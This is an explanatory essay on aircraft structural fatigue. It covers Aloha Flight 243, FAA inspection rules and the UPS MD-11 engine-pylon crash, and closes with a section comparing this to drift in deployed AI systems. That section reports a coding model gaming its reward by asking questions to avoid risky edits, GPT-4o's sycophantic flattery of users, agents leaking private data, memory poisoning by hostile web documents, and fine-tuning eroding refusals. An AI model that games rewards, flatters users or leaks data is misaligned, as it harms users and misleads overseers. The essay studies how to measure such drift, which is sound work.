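Boeing had designed the 737's fuselage to survive a large crack in its skin. Metal bands called tear straps reinforced the skin at intervals and were supposed to stop a running crack. The skin between them would then open like a flap and let the air out safely. Poe (1993), in *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, writes that the design should have limited the damage to less than two frame spacings, or about 40 inches.

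This assumption affected the inspections as well as the design. When engineers drew up the supplemental inspections for older airliners, they left out any structure whose failure would be obvious. They included the thin fuselage skin in this category because they expected a flap to open and release the pressure before the damage became catastrophic. The 737's supplemental programme, due by November 1985, therefore required no special inspection for cracks in the skin.

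The FAA notes that several tests and the fleet's history had seemed to confirm the assumption. But Poe points out that designers had not originally considered multiple-site damage. A test with one long crack in otherwise sound skin can support the assumption without showing what happens when the skin on both sides of a strap is already cracked.

Like the joints, the tear straps relied on adhesive, and from 1974 airlines reported that the adhesive holding them to the skin was failing. A loose strap takes less load off a crack, so failed adhesive could both start the cracks and weaken the structure meant to stop them.

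### Warnings before the accident

Airlines first reported corrosion in the lap joints in 1970. That year Boeing issued a service bulletin (a notice recommending work on aircraft already in use) that told airlines to seal the joints, but sealing them was only partly effective. In 1972 Boeing stopped producing the cold-bonded joint and introduced a thicker one in which the rivets carried the load. It also issued a bulletin on inspecting existing joints for corrosion, and in 1974 extended it to cover fatigue cracks, which nobody had yet seen in service.

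By 1987 cracks had appeared in the joints at stringers S-4L, S-4R, S-10R and S-14R on various aircraft. Boeing raised its bulletin to alert status and recommended inspecting all the lap joints. The FAA then issued airworthiness directive 87-21-08, which made inspection mandatory only at S-4L and S-4R and so did not cover the joint that failed on Flight 243. An FAA employee later testified that the agency had considered the S-4 joints more likely to crack and had taken the amount of work into account.

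Aloha inspected the accident aircraft under this directive in November 1987. Inspectors found cracks at S-4R by eye and had them repaired in two places. After the accident, investigators examined a recovered piece of that joint and found more cracks, some visible to the naked eye, between the repairs. Analysis showed that an eddy-current instrument could have detected these cracks in November. Aloha's staff said they had used one, but there was no mention of this in the maintenance records.

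The inspection was hard to do well. The directive called for a close look at about 1,300 rivets, and possibly an eddy-current check of about 360 rivets on each cracked panel. At half a minute per rivet, the visual inspection alone would take almost eleven hours. Inspectors worked on scaffolding at night, sometimes roped to the hangar roof, looking for tiny cracks under several layers of paint. The NTSB observed that people who check many rivets without finding a crack naturally begin to expect that they won't find one. The inspector who found the S-4R cracks had received two hours of formal training in crack-detection methods.

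Multiple-site damage should help inspectors by giving them many chances to find at least one crack, and they did find some at S-4R. But a crack at one rivet hole is a reason to suspect every similar hole that has carried the same load for the same number of flights. Aloha had previously found a crack at S-10R, the counterpart of the failed joint on the other side of the fuselage. The NTSB thought the airline should have responded by inspecting every joint on Boeing's list.

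Boeing had evaluated Aloha's maintenance and told the airline that its high-cycle 737s had deteriorated. It discussed its findings only with Aloha, and the FAA inspector responsible for the airline was denied access to them. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets along the lap joints of almost every 737 in Aloha's fleet. The NTSB concluded that pilots and mechanics had come to accept these signs of corrosion as normal.

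### Who was to blame

The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the broken-down adhesive and fatigue damage. The board also criticised Aloha's management for poor supervision, and the FAA for not properly evaluating the airline's maintenance and not requiring inspection of all the lap joints. The last contributing factor it listed was that Boeing had not developed, and the FAA had not required, a complete permanent repair after the early production problems.

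The board adopted these findings by four votes to one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident* (1989), the dissenter, Joseph Nall, wanted the airline system to share responsibility for failing to deal with ageing aircraft earlier. Aloha's president, Maurice Myers, claimed the airline had complied with FAA requirements and industry standards, and disputed that the cracks were detectable.

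The evidence from S-4R contradicts Myers on detectability, at least for that joint. Nall had a stronger case, because airlines reported similar cracks throughout the fleet after the accident, and even a perfect inspection under the 1987 directive would have left S-10L unexamined. Aloha's failings explain why its aircraft were in such poor condition, but Boeing's design and the FAA's limited directive exposed other airlines to the same kind of failure.

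Matt Austin, a mechanical engineer and former boiler inspector, proposed a disputed explanation for why the fuselage tore open so widely. He agreed that fatigue cracks had weakened it but, as Stoller reported for USA Today in 2001, thought that a flap had opened as designed, leaving a hole about 10 inches square. In his account, the escaping air then pulled the flight attendant into the hole, and her body briefly blocked it. Austin argued that the sudden stop in airflow caused a pressure spike, called a fluid hammer, which ripped the fuselage apart. His main evidence was a mark on the outside of the aircraft, about 5 ft behind where the NTSB thought the break-up had begun.

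James Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, accepted that a fluid hammer could be devastating at that altitude but rejected Austin's account of the flight attendant's role. Brian Richardson, who had led the NTSB's study of the break-up, said Austin might have found the cause and had correctly identified an error in the reported starting point. He still stood by the board's findings because he did not think the hole had stayed small long enough for anything to block it. Boeing said its 1965 simulations of a blocked 40-inch hole showed only that the cabin kept its pressure longer.

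A rough calculation suggests that Austin exaggerated in claiming a spike up to several orders of magnitude above the design pressure. When a flow stops suddenly, the pressure rise is approximately the fluid's density times the speed of sound times the speed of the flow. Cabin air has a density of about 1 kg per cubic metre, and it escapes through a simple hole at no more than roughly the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. This gives a rise of 1 × 340 × 340 pascals, or about 0.12 MPa, around twice an airliner's normal pressure difference.

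A local spike of 0.12 MPa might still break a badly cracked joint, so the calculation does not rule out Austin's sequence of events. The FAA told him in 1998 that it intended to study the idea, but later said it could not because Congress had cut its research budget. Without such a study or the missing wreckage, the NTSB's explanation is better supported, since a line of linked cracks can account for the break-up without a fluid hammer.

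### Testing to two lifetimes

In May 1989 the FAA ordered $142 million of modifications to older Boeing 727s, 737s and 747s. Airlines had to make the changes when an aircraft reached a given age or number of flights. Previously the FAA had required such work only when inspections revealed a problem.

The NTSB wanted manufacturers to look for multiple-site damage before it appeared in service, so it recommended full-scale fatigue tests to at least twice an aircraft's projected economic life, both for new designs and for existing ones not already tested this way. Engineers would then examine the structure to find which parts were prone to multiple-site damage. A whole airframe contains thousands of similar holes, so testing one can reveal patterns of cracking that would not appear in a small specimen.

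In 1998 the FAA amended rule 25.571, its fatigue rule for large airliners. Manufacturers of new aircraft types had to show, with enough full-scale test evidence, that widespread fatigue damage would not occur within the design service goal, the number of flights or hours they designed the aircraft to last. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) records an objection that two lifetimes of testing cannot ensure this, because no test reproduces every aircraft's construction and history. The FAA agreed, but kept the wording of the rule and addressed the problem in its guidance.

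The objection is right because fatigue life varies from one airframe to another. Suppose the goal is 60,000 flights and the test airframe lasts twice that, 120,000. If its fatigue life happened to be 50 per cent longer than average, the average aircraft would last 80,000 flights. An aircraft that lasted only 70 per cent as long as the average would develop widespread damage at 56,000 flights, before reaching the goal.

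A test also provides little information about damage that takes years to develop. The adhesive in the Aloha aircraft failed partly because of corrosion, and a laboratory test that compresses decades of flights into a much shorter time would probably leave a good bond intact. The FAA defended full-scale testing as indispensable but incomplete, to be combined with inspections of aircraft in service.

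### The limit of validity

The 1998 amendment covered new designs up to their service goal, but many older airliners had already passed theirs. In November 2010 the FAA adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to set a limit of validity for each model. The limit is the number of flights, flying hours or both for which test evidence supports the aircraft's maintenance programme. An airline may not fly an aircraft beyond the limit unless the FAA approves an extension.

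The rule covers most existing turbine airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 75,000 lb, and all new transport category types regardless of weight. Manufacturers must show by test and analysis that widespread fatigue damage will not occur before the limit, and can also use service records and examinations of dismantled old aircraft. They may assume that airlines will replace or modify certain parts before then. Anyone can apply to extend a limit by supplying the same kind of evidence for the longer period.

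A new aircraft type can enter service before its fatigue test is finished, but until then no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test airframe has completed, according to the text of rule 25.571 on LegalFix. If the test has reached 40,000 simulated flights, any aircraft that reaches 20,000 flights must stop flying until the test progresses.

Several airlines opposed the 2010 rule. They argued that Aloha was the last catastrophic accident directly attributable to widespread fatigue damage, and that better maintenance might have prevented it. The FAA replied with a list of later failures, but the fatal ones involved three old firefighting aircraft, which are weak evidence about airliners. The airliner cases were mostly near misses. In 1998 a technician working on a Delta 727 happened to notice two small cracks, which turned out to be the ends of a hidden crack 20 inches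 long. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than its design goal of 60,000, and no mandatory inspection for such cracks was yet in effect.

The limits were also less restrictive than the airlines feared. Some manufacturers told the FAA that they planned to set them 33 to 180 per cent above the design service goal. An aircraft with a goal of 60,000 flights would then have a limit of about 80,000 to 168,000. The FAA expected the rule to force only one aircraft into retirement in 20 years, at a present-value cost of $3.6 million. It estimated the benefits at $4.8 million, counting the emergency groundings that the rule would prevent but not the accidents. Most of the added safety would have to come from the modifications needed to reach the limits.

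By setting a limit, the FAA conceded that inspections cannot keep an ageing airframe safe indefinitely. It had issued about 100 directives on widespread fatigue damage (WFD) since 1988. Most began with inspections, but these were not enough, and the FAA later replaced the majority of them with wider inspections or mandatory modifications. Mechanics and painters had found many of the cracks by chance while doing other work. The FAA concluded that the small cracks are too hard to detect and link up too quickly, and that in general "the only way to address WFD is by modifying or replacing structure".

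The limit of validity therefore brings back the fixed retirement age of the safe-life approach. But the limit is based on how far the evidence extends, so new tests can raise it without any change to the aircraft. The FAA first proposed calling it the "initial operational limit", and adopted the current name after manufacturers and airlines argued that the limit reflected what engineers knew about the structure.

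That knowledge can be wrong. The Air Force used a 1962 fatigue test of the KC-135 tanker to estimate that its wing had a safe life of about 13,000 hours, but the test had included occasional very heavy loads, which slowed the cracks. An expert panel later concluded from a more realistic test and inspections of dismantled wings that widespread fatigue damage was beginning at 8,000 to 9,000 hours.

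Engineers similarly lowered their estimate for the wing joints of the C-141 transport from 45,000 to 37,000 hours, when some aircraft had already flown more than 37,000 hours. The Air Force could ground those aircraft, replace their lower wing surfaces or inspect the surfaces much more often. The last option is an exception to the FAA's view that inspection cannot work, but keeping a C-141 safe by inspection alone would mean checking more than 6,000 fastener holes every 120 days until the aircraft retired.

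## Learning from cracks found in service

Engineers learned that the KC-135's wing was ageing early partly by taking apart wings that had flown for years. Airliner inspection schedules also need correcting with evidence from service, because the manufacturer draws up the first schedule before any airline has flown the aircraft, using assumed loads and an assumed flaw. Mechanics later find cracks that nobody predicted. Such a crack may be a one-off or the first of many, since other aircraft of the type have the same parts and carry similar loads. Regulators therefore require airlines and manufacturers to report serious structural damage, so that a crack in one aircraft can lead to inspections of the whole fleet.

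### From a mechanic to the whole fleet

A mechanic who finds a crack records it in the airline's maintenance system, and the airline's engineers decide how to deal with it. They may have to file a service difficulty report with the FAA. If they have no approved repair, they ask the manufacturer for one. The FAA and the manufacturer can therefore learn of the same crack separately, or only one of them may learn of it.

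The manufacturer must also report to the FAA any significant failure of primary structure caused by fatigue, corrosion or lack of strength. Under an agreement Boeing signed with the FAA in 2005, an internal safety board judges the risk in such cases, and the company reports them to the agency. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Boeing submits about 4,000 reports a year in this way. About half concern potential safety issues, and 50 to 100 of those lead to airworthiness directives.

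Boeing can also write to airlines directly, using service letters mostly for routine information and service bulletins for more important matters. An airline can decline to follow a service letter, but it must obey an airworthiness directive from the FAA. The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive for comment before making it final, though in an emergency it can ground a fleet within days.

Only a few per cent of potential safety issues lead to a directive, so the initial judgement of risk matters a great deal. Boeing's engineers got that judgement wrong in 2007 for a bearing in the MD-11.

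### How UPS Flight 2976 lost its engine

On 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, when its left engine tore away from the wing along with the pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The aircraft climbed to about 30 ft, struck a warehouse roof and crashed into industrial buildings. The crash killed all three pilots and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later. The aircraft had made 21,043 flights and flown about 92,992 hours, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*.

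The rear of each pylon hangs from the wing by two lugs, which are metal loops set one behind the other. A single spherical bearing sits in the holes of both lugs, and a bolt through the bearing connects them to a forked fitting on the wing. The bearing is a steel ball inside a ring called the race, and it lets the pylon move slightly as the loads on the pylon change.

The bearing race had split into a front half and a rear half. Fatigue cracks had started around the whole circumference, at the edge of a quarter-inch-wide grease groove on the inside of the race, and grown outwards. They covered about 75 per cent of the fracture surface before the remaining metal broke from overload, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*.

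An intact race spreads the engine's load across both lugs. Once it splits, the halves can slide apart and press unevenly on the lugs, which then crack as well. The NTSB found fatigue cracks on both sides of the rear lug, at the edge of the hole facing the front lug. The front lug had fatigue cracks on one side only, and its other side broke entirely from overload. Both lugs broke just after the pilots raised the nose for take-off, when the tension on them was highest. The engine swung forward and up, and passed over the fuselage.

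The MD-11 has three engines, and losing one should not by itself stop it from climbing. The flight recorder showed small disturbances in the speed of the tail engine after the left engine came off, and the NTSB is studying why the aircraft could not gain height. McDonnell Douglas developed the MD-11 from the DC-10. In 1979 a DC-10 also lost its left engine, along with the pylon, on take-off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Investigators blamed improper maintenance.

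The NTSB held a public hearing on the Louisville accident on 19 and 20 May 2026. In her closing remarks (NTSB, 2026), the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said she hoped to have the final report by May 2027. As of late November 2026, the board appears not to have published the report or announced a probable cause. The sequence from race to lugs is well supported by laboratory evidence and by similar damage on other aircraft, but the board has yet to decide how much each organisation contributed.

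### Ten earlier failures

Investigators found ten earlier failures of this bearing on other MD-11s. In the first, in 2002, the race broke in half and the front lug bent, which left a gap of 0.032 inches (0.8 mm) between the tops of the lugs. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, told the airline to replace the bearing at once and the whole rear mount at the next heavy maintenance visit. Aviation Week reports that investigators found no sign of a formal safety review. Boeing no longer has the analysis it made at the time.

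In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race, along with a cracked lug, on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to grind out, so Boeing recommended replacing the rear mount. This time its safety board reviewed the case and concluded that it was "not a safety issue". The board reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lugs fail, because a crack in a lug would hardly grow, and that if one lug did break, the other would carry the load. It also expected mechanics to find any problem in time, because they alternated between two kinds of visual inspection, each done every 60 months, and so would look at the mount every 30 months.

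The cracked lug was evidence against the first of these arguments. If the calculation predicted almost no growth but mechanics found a crack too large to grind out, either something other than fatigue caused the crack or the lug carried loads that the calculation omitted. Melanie Violette, an FAA safety adviser, testified that information about this crack never entered the formal review process. She thought the decision might have been very different if it had.

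Boeing relied on the second lug as a fail-safe, but a broken race can damage both lugs at once. The argument about inspections did not match what UPS did. UPS required both visual inspections every 72 months, and mechanics did both on the accident aircraft on the same day, 28 October 2021. The next were due in October 2027, so up to six years could pass between visual inspections of the mount.

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove. In a service letter of May 2008, it recommended the new version to airlines and described one incident, the failure of September 2007, but did not mention the cracked lug. Within nine months it received three more reports of problems with these bearings. One came from UPS, and another involved a bent lug with a gap of 0.027 inches. Boeing updated the letter in February 2011 to describe four race failures on three aircraft. It again omitted the lug damage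 and told airlines that a broken bearing would not endanger a flight. Airlines could still fit the old type of bearing as a replacement.

UPS's engineers reviewed both letters and decided that neither required action. David Springer, a senior engineering director at the airline, told the hearing that UPS relied on the manufacturer to judge whether a problem was critical to safety. His colleague Shannon Deckard said that UPS would have been more concerned if it had known about the damage to the lugs. This is plausible, because a reader of either letter would have learned that the bearing could break, but not that the break could damage the part holding the engine on.

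Of the ten failures, five were reported only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, and two to both. The most recent, on a FedEx aircraft in December 2022, was reported to neither. In August 2007 FedEx told the FAA about a broken race, and Boeing approved the replacement of that bearing, apparently without learning that it had broken. The FAA therefore had at most four of the ten cases in which to look for a pattern. Those reports were hard to search, partly because part names and codes were inconsistent, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, a news item on the first day of the hearing.

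### An inspection that could find only a broken bearing

The bearing cracks started on the inner surface of the race, where the ball and the lugs hid them. A mechanic looking at the mount from outside could notice a problem only after the race had split and its halves had moved far enough to stick out of the lugs. The visual inspection was like the C check on the Dan-Air 707, which could find a broken chord but not a cracked one. Inspecting the mount this way could prevent an accident only if the lugs lasted until the next inspection after the race split.

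UPS did not require its mechanics to look for a protruding bearing race. In ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026), Chris Hentz, a vice president of the maintenance company that inspected the aircraft in 2021, says that UPS asked only for a corrosion check. UPS replied that Boeing had put the improved check in the maintenance manual but never in the federally approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory. Both companies pointed out that Boeing's letter was ambiguous, because it called for changes to the bearing inspection but described the existing inspections as sufficient.

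UPS has a reasonable explanation for not making the check compulsory, but it had less excuse than an airline that knew of the problem only from a letter. One of its own aircraft had suffered a bearing failure by early 2009, and looking for a protruding race would have added little work to an inspection UPS already required. The check might not have saved Flight 2976, however, because it would have helped in October 2021 only if the race had already split, and nobody has published an estimate of when that happened.

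Mechanics greased the bearing on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the crash, in a routine task separate from the inspections. The race had probably broken by then, since fatigue cracks in the lugs would have needed time to grow after the break.

### The lug inspection that moved from 19,900 to 29,260 flights

The maintenance programme also included inspecting the lugs with instruments that can detect cracks too small to see, originally due when an aircraft reached 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first of these inspections for 104 important parts of the MD-11, including the lugs, so that airlines could combine large maintenance jobs and keep aircraft out of service for less time. The first inspection of the lugs was moved to 29,260 flights (29,200 in the NTSB's preliminary report). Newsday (2026), which dates the request to 2015, reports that the FAA approved it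 after a month's review without asking for more information.

The old limit of 19,900 flights would have applied to the aircraft that crashed, which had made 21,043 flights, 1,143 more than the limit. Its records show that nobody had carried out the close inspection. The FAA certified the MD-11 in 1990, so the aircraft had averaged at least 600 flights a year. At that rate it would have reached the old limit less than two years before the accident.

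Newsday concludes that the original schedule might have prevented the crash. It would have done so only if the inspection at 19,900 flights had revealed a problem. If the bearing race had already split, mechanics examining the lugs closely would very probably have noticed. If it split at 20,500 flights, they could have found sound lugs, reassembled the mount with a cracked bearing inside, and returned the aircraft to service.

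The old limit of 19,900 flights was also too late for the failures Boeing already knew about. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, lists five races that broke between 2002 and 2009, after 6,058, 8,515, 8,663, 11,172 and 13,650 flights. Boeing nevertheless supported its request with a fatigue calculation from the original certification, and Homendy complained at the hearing that "seemingly no one looked at these in-service failures". Boeing's Justin Konopaske could not say whether the engineers had considered them, but agreed that the company should have told the FAA about them when it applied.

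Calculations for lugs with a sound bearing are a poor guide to lugs with a broken one. If a split race doubled the stress at the edge of a lug's hole, then with the growth exponent of 3 used earlier, crack growth would take about 3,660 flights instead of 29,260. The doubling is only an illustration, since no published figure gives the real increase, but it shows why the bearing's condition could matter more than the choice between the two limits.

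The manufacturers had classified the bearing in a way that didn't require this calculation. Rule 25.571 focuses on principal structural elements, the parts that carry significant loads and whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Rohr, which supplied the pylon, put the lugs in this class but not the bearing. An FAA witness quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* (2026) now thinks the bearing belongs there too, because its failure can shorten the fatigue life of the lugs. The manufacturers had considered whether a broken bearing would release the engine immediately, but overlooked the slower damage to the lugs.

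UPS grounded its MD-11s three days after the accident, on Boeing's recommendation. A day later the FAA prohibited any MD-11 from flying until its operator had inspected it and corrected any faults by an approved method. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) replaced that order with one that also covered the similar DC-10.

UPS retired its MD-11s, but FedEx resumed flying its own in May 2026 with new bearings. It must replace them every 4,000 flights, which is about two-thirds of the shortest life among the five listed failures. That is a thin margin compared with a usual scatter factor, but the new design has no groove and should last longer. The lugs are also now inspected separately, every 450 flights according to Flying's *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component* (2026).

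### Findings that did lead to inspections

The FAA has acted on much less evidence than ten broken bearings. In 2021 one operator found a crack in a flange close to the lugs of the rear pylon mount on an aircraft from the DC-10 family. In response, the FAA ordered inspections of the same area on every DC-10 and MD-10. One report was enough, probably because the crack was in the mount itself, which engineers already recognised as critical, whereas the MD-11 reports concerned a part that Boeing believed could break harmlessly.

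The FAA can issue an order even before a crack is found. In March 2026, its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) dealt with scribe lines on some Boeing 767s. These are scratches in the skin, typically left by a sharp tool when someone removes paint or sealant. Operators had reported them at skin joints and around external repairs. A fatigue crack can start from such a scratch long after the scratch is made.

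In August 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of an estimated 471 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft for cracks that had appeared in older 737s but that nobody had found on a MAX. The cracks were in a metal sheet that reinforces the fuselage around openings such as doors. The FAA reasoned that Boeing designs and builds the two generations in a similar way, so the newer aircraft could crack there too. ABC News' *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (2026) reports that Boeing sent airlines inspection instructions for the older aircraft in 2019 and that the FAA made those inspections compulsory in 2021. The FAA proposed the MAX order in November 2025, and it took effect on 10 September 2026.

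Seven years separated the first instructions from the order for the MAX. The delay was less dangerous than it sounds, because these aircraft are younger than the ones that cracked and Boeing had already extended its recommended inspections to them. Even so, for most of that time an airline could lawfully have ignored a recommendation.

The November 2026 order on Boeing 757 repairs, which takes effect on 28 December, followed airline reports of cracks where mechanics had reinforced frames in the lower fuselage. Le Journal de l'Aviation reports that some of these repairs had no documentation, or no known schedule of inspections based on crack growth. Engineers cannot set an inspection interval for a repair they don't know about, so operators first have to find out what repairs each aircraft has. The FAA puts the initial work at up to 263 hours per aircraft and the cost for the 427 US-registered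 aircraft at about $9.55 million. FedEx and the trade association Airlines for America asked for another 36 months for some types of repair, arguing that aircraft might otherwise have to stop flying. The FAA refused, because undetected cracks could leave an important part too weak for the highest loads expected in service.

### How often the system misses something

These orders show that a report from one airline can lead to inspections across a fleet, and even of a newer model. We cannot tell from them how many accidents the inspections prevented, since many of the cracks might never have become critical. We also cannot use them to estimate how often engineers wrongly dismiss a finding, because a dismissed finding produces no directive and engineers may discover the mistake only after an accident. For 23 years after the first MD-11 report, no aircraft crashed because of a broken bearing,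 so the accident record seemed to support Boeing's judgement.

A better test would be for independent engineers to re-examine a random sample of findings that manufacturers had judged harmless. The sample would have to be large, because if the true error rate were 1 per cent, the engineers would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). Boeing submits roughly 2,000 reports a year that it does not class as potential safety issues, so an error rate of 1 per cent would mean about 20 were misjudged. Most of these would probably be harmless, but the engineers could not tell which in advance.

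Even a large sample of that kind would omit the 2002 failure, which apparently never entered Boeing's formal process, and the 2022 failure, which nobody reported to Boeing or the FAA. Finding such cases requires examining the aircraft as well as the files. After the accident, UPS inspected its 26 remaining MD-11s and found broken races on three. Investigators had traced only ten earlier failures, from several airlines over more than two decades, so many other broken bearings had probably gone unnoticed or unreported.

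## What drift means in a deployed AI system

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and running the model afterwards, even a billion times, does not change them, whereas every flight slightly changes the metal in an aircraft. If an AI system gets worse with use, the cause must be something other than wear.

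### Where a change could build up

A language model reads text and produces more text. Its context is everything it reads before producing the next piece: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The context has a limited length.

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser or a file system. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is text or records that an agent stores during one task and reads in later ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this long-term memory from the short-term context.

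Drift is a lasting change in a deployed AI system's behaviour that builds up through its own operation or learning. It can happen in three ways. A developer can keep training the model on data from its use, which changes the weights. An agent can accumulate persistent memory, which changes what the model reads. A single session can also run so long that earlier exchanges fill the context and affect later answers. This last case is borderline because the change ends with the session, although an agent's session can last for days.

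Other writers use the word differently. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) defines agent drift as a progressive decline in agents' behaviour, decisions and coordination over long sequences of interactions. Rath estimates that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions, but this figure comes from simulated workflows, so it is not evidence about real agents.

Drift through changes to a model's weights has happened in a commercial product. Cursor, a programming tool company, retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, then tests and releases the new version.

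At one point Composer began making fewer edits to users' code. Part of its score depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it could avoid a bad score on a risky task by asking the user a question instead. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the scoring. Jackson and colleagues write that the editing rate would otherwise have fallen steeply, but they don't say how far it fell. The fault made Composer less useful rather than dangerous, but it was still drift because it built up as the model learned from its own use.

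### Changes that look like drift

An AI system can behave worse because its tasks have become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email agent through a mailbox from the energy company Enron, with 1,867 messages from January 2000 to August 2001. Enron was approaching collapse, and the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. The agent's running total of violations, such as leaking private information, kept rising, but so did the total for a copy of the agent with no memory. A running total can never fall, so only the gap between the two totals is evidence about the effect of memory.

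An attacker can also change an agent's behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a hostile document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. The delay makes this look like drift, even though a single deliberate act caused it.

Random variation can also look like drift. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request on Monday and answer it on Tuesday. A few bad answers in a row don't show that anything has changed.

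Finally, a developer may have replaced the model. An update can change behaviour overnight, and users may not know that it has happened.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

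This sudden change could easily have looked gradual to a user. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, so regular users had seen its manner change before. A user might also have needed several conversations to notice that the praise was excessive.

The update was not drift, because OpenAI changed the weights in one step. But it is a hard case, because part of the cause came from the model's use. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier explanation in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If OpenAI had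 instead retrained the model on such ratings every few hours, the same fault could have built up as drift.

OpenAI also found that what ChatGPT remembered about a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Some long-standing users may therefore have felt the effects of an update and accumulated memory at the same time.

The new version had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Like the C checks on the Dan-Air 707, they could detect only the kind of fault they were designed for.

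### Comparing a used system with a reset one

To measure drift, testers can give the same fixed set of tasks to the used system and to an identical copy reset to its starting state. If *u*ₙ is the proportion of test tasks on which the system acts unsafely after *n* tasks in service, and *u*₀ is the proportion for the reset copy, then

drift after *n* tasks = *u*ₙ − *u*₀

Testers reset the copy according to where the change might be. For continued training, they reload the original weights. For memory, they remove what the agent has stored, which gives a stateless control. For a long session, they put the same request in a new conversation. Al-Tawaha and colleagues save snapshots of the memory and prevent the agent from adding to them during testing, so that the test itself doesn't change the system.

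Suppose an office agent acts unsafely on 10 per cent of tasks that involve confidential data and 2 per cent of other tasks, and these rates never change. Over three months, confidential tasks rise from 100 to 400 in every 1,000. The fixed test has 1,000 tasks, 200 of them confidential. The table gives the expected number of unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks.

| Month | Confidential tasks in service | Unsafe actions in service | Unsafe in test, used system | Unsafe in test, reset copy | Difference |
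|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 250 | 40 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 400 | 52 | 36 | 36 | 0 |

Unsafe actions in service rise by 86 per cent, but the agent has not drifted. Its users have given it riskier work.

The raw count can also hide drift. If confidential tasks fall from 400 to 100 in every 1,000 while both failure rates double, unsafe actions in service rise only from 52 to 56. On the fixed test, the count doubles from 36 to 72, a drift of 3.6 percentage points.

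A real test rarely gives a difference of exactly zero. With these failure rates and 1,000 test tasks, two identical systems would differ by more than about 1.6 percentage points one time in twenty. Detecting a drift of half a point would take a much larger test or many repetitions.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues use a related measure. They count a violation as caused by memory only if the agent with memory acts unsafely, the copy without memory handles the same task safely, and they can trace the unsafe content to the memory. The last condition matters because, if the two runs were independent, about 34 of the 1,000 test tasks in the example above would meet the first two by chance, even with no drift. Their measure doesn't subtract tasks that memory made safer, so it can be higher than the net difference.

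The starting state also has to stay fixed. A company that releases a version every five hours produces about 33 a week. If each were half a percentage point worse than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but the total decline over the week would be more than 16 points.

A reset comparison alone does not rule out an update or an attack. If the reset copy runs the current model with an empty memory, an update affects both systems equally and cancels out. But if testers reload old weights, one large update and many small ones can produce the same difference, so they also need a record of when the weights changed. A poisoned memory would raise the used system's failure rate just as drift would, so someone would have to find out where the stored text came from to tell the two apart.

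### Repeated training on harmless data

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Customers often fine-tune these models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others reported that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when all the examples are harmless. More recent studies have repeated the fine-tuning several times to see whether the effect accumulates.

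Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and they tried all six possible orders. At each stage they gave the model 240 harmful requests and used another AI model to judge whether it had complied. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with, averaged over the six orders.

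| Model | Before training | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 23.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 68.7 |

Both models ended up complying with more harmful requests, whatever the order of the tasks. But more than 60 per cent of the average rise came with the first task, whereas a fatigue crack grows most near the end of its life. Training could also reduce harmful compliance. In one sequence, training on code cut Mistral's rate from 72.9 to 57.9 per cent.

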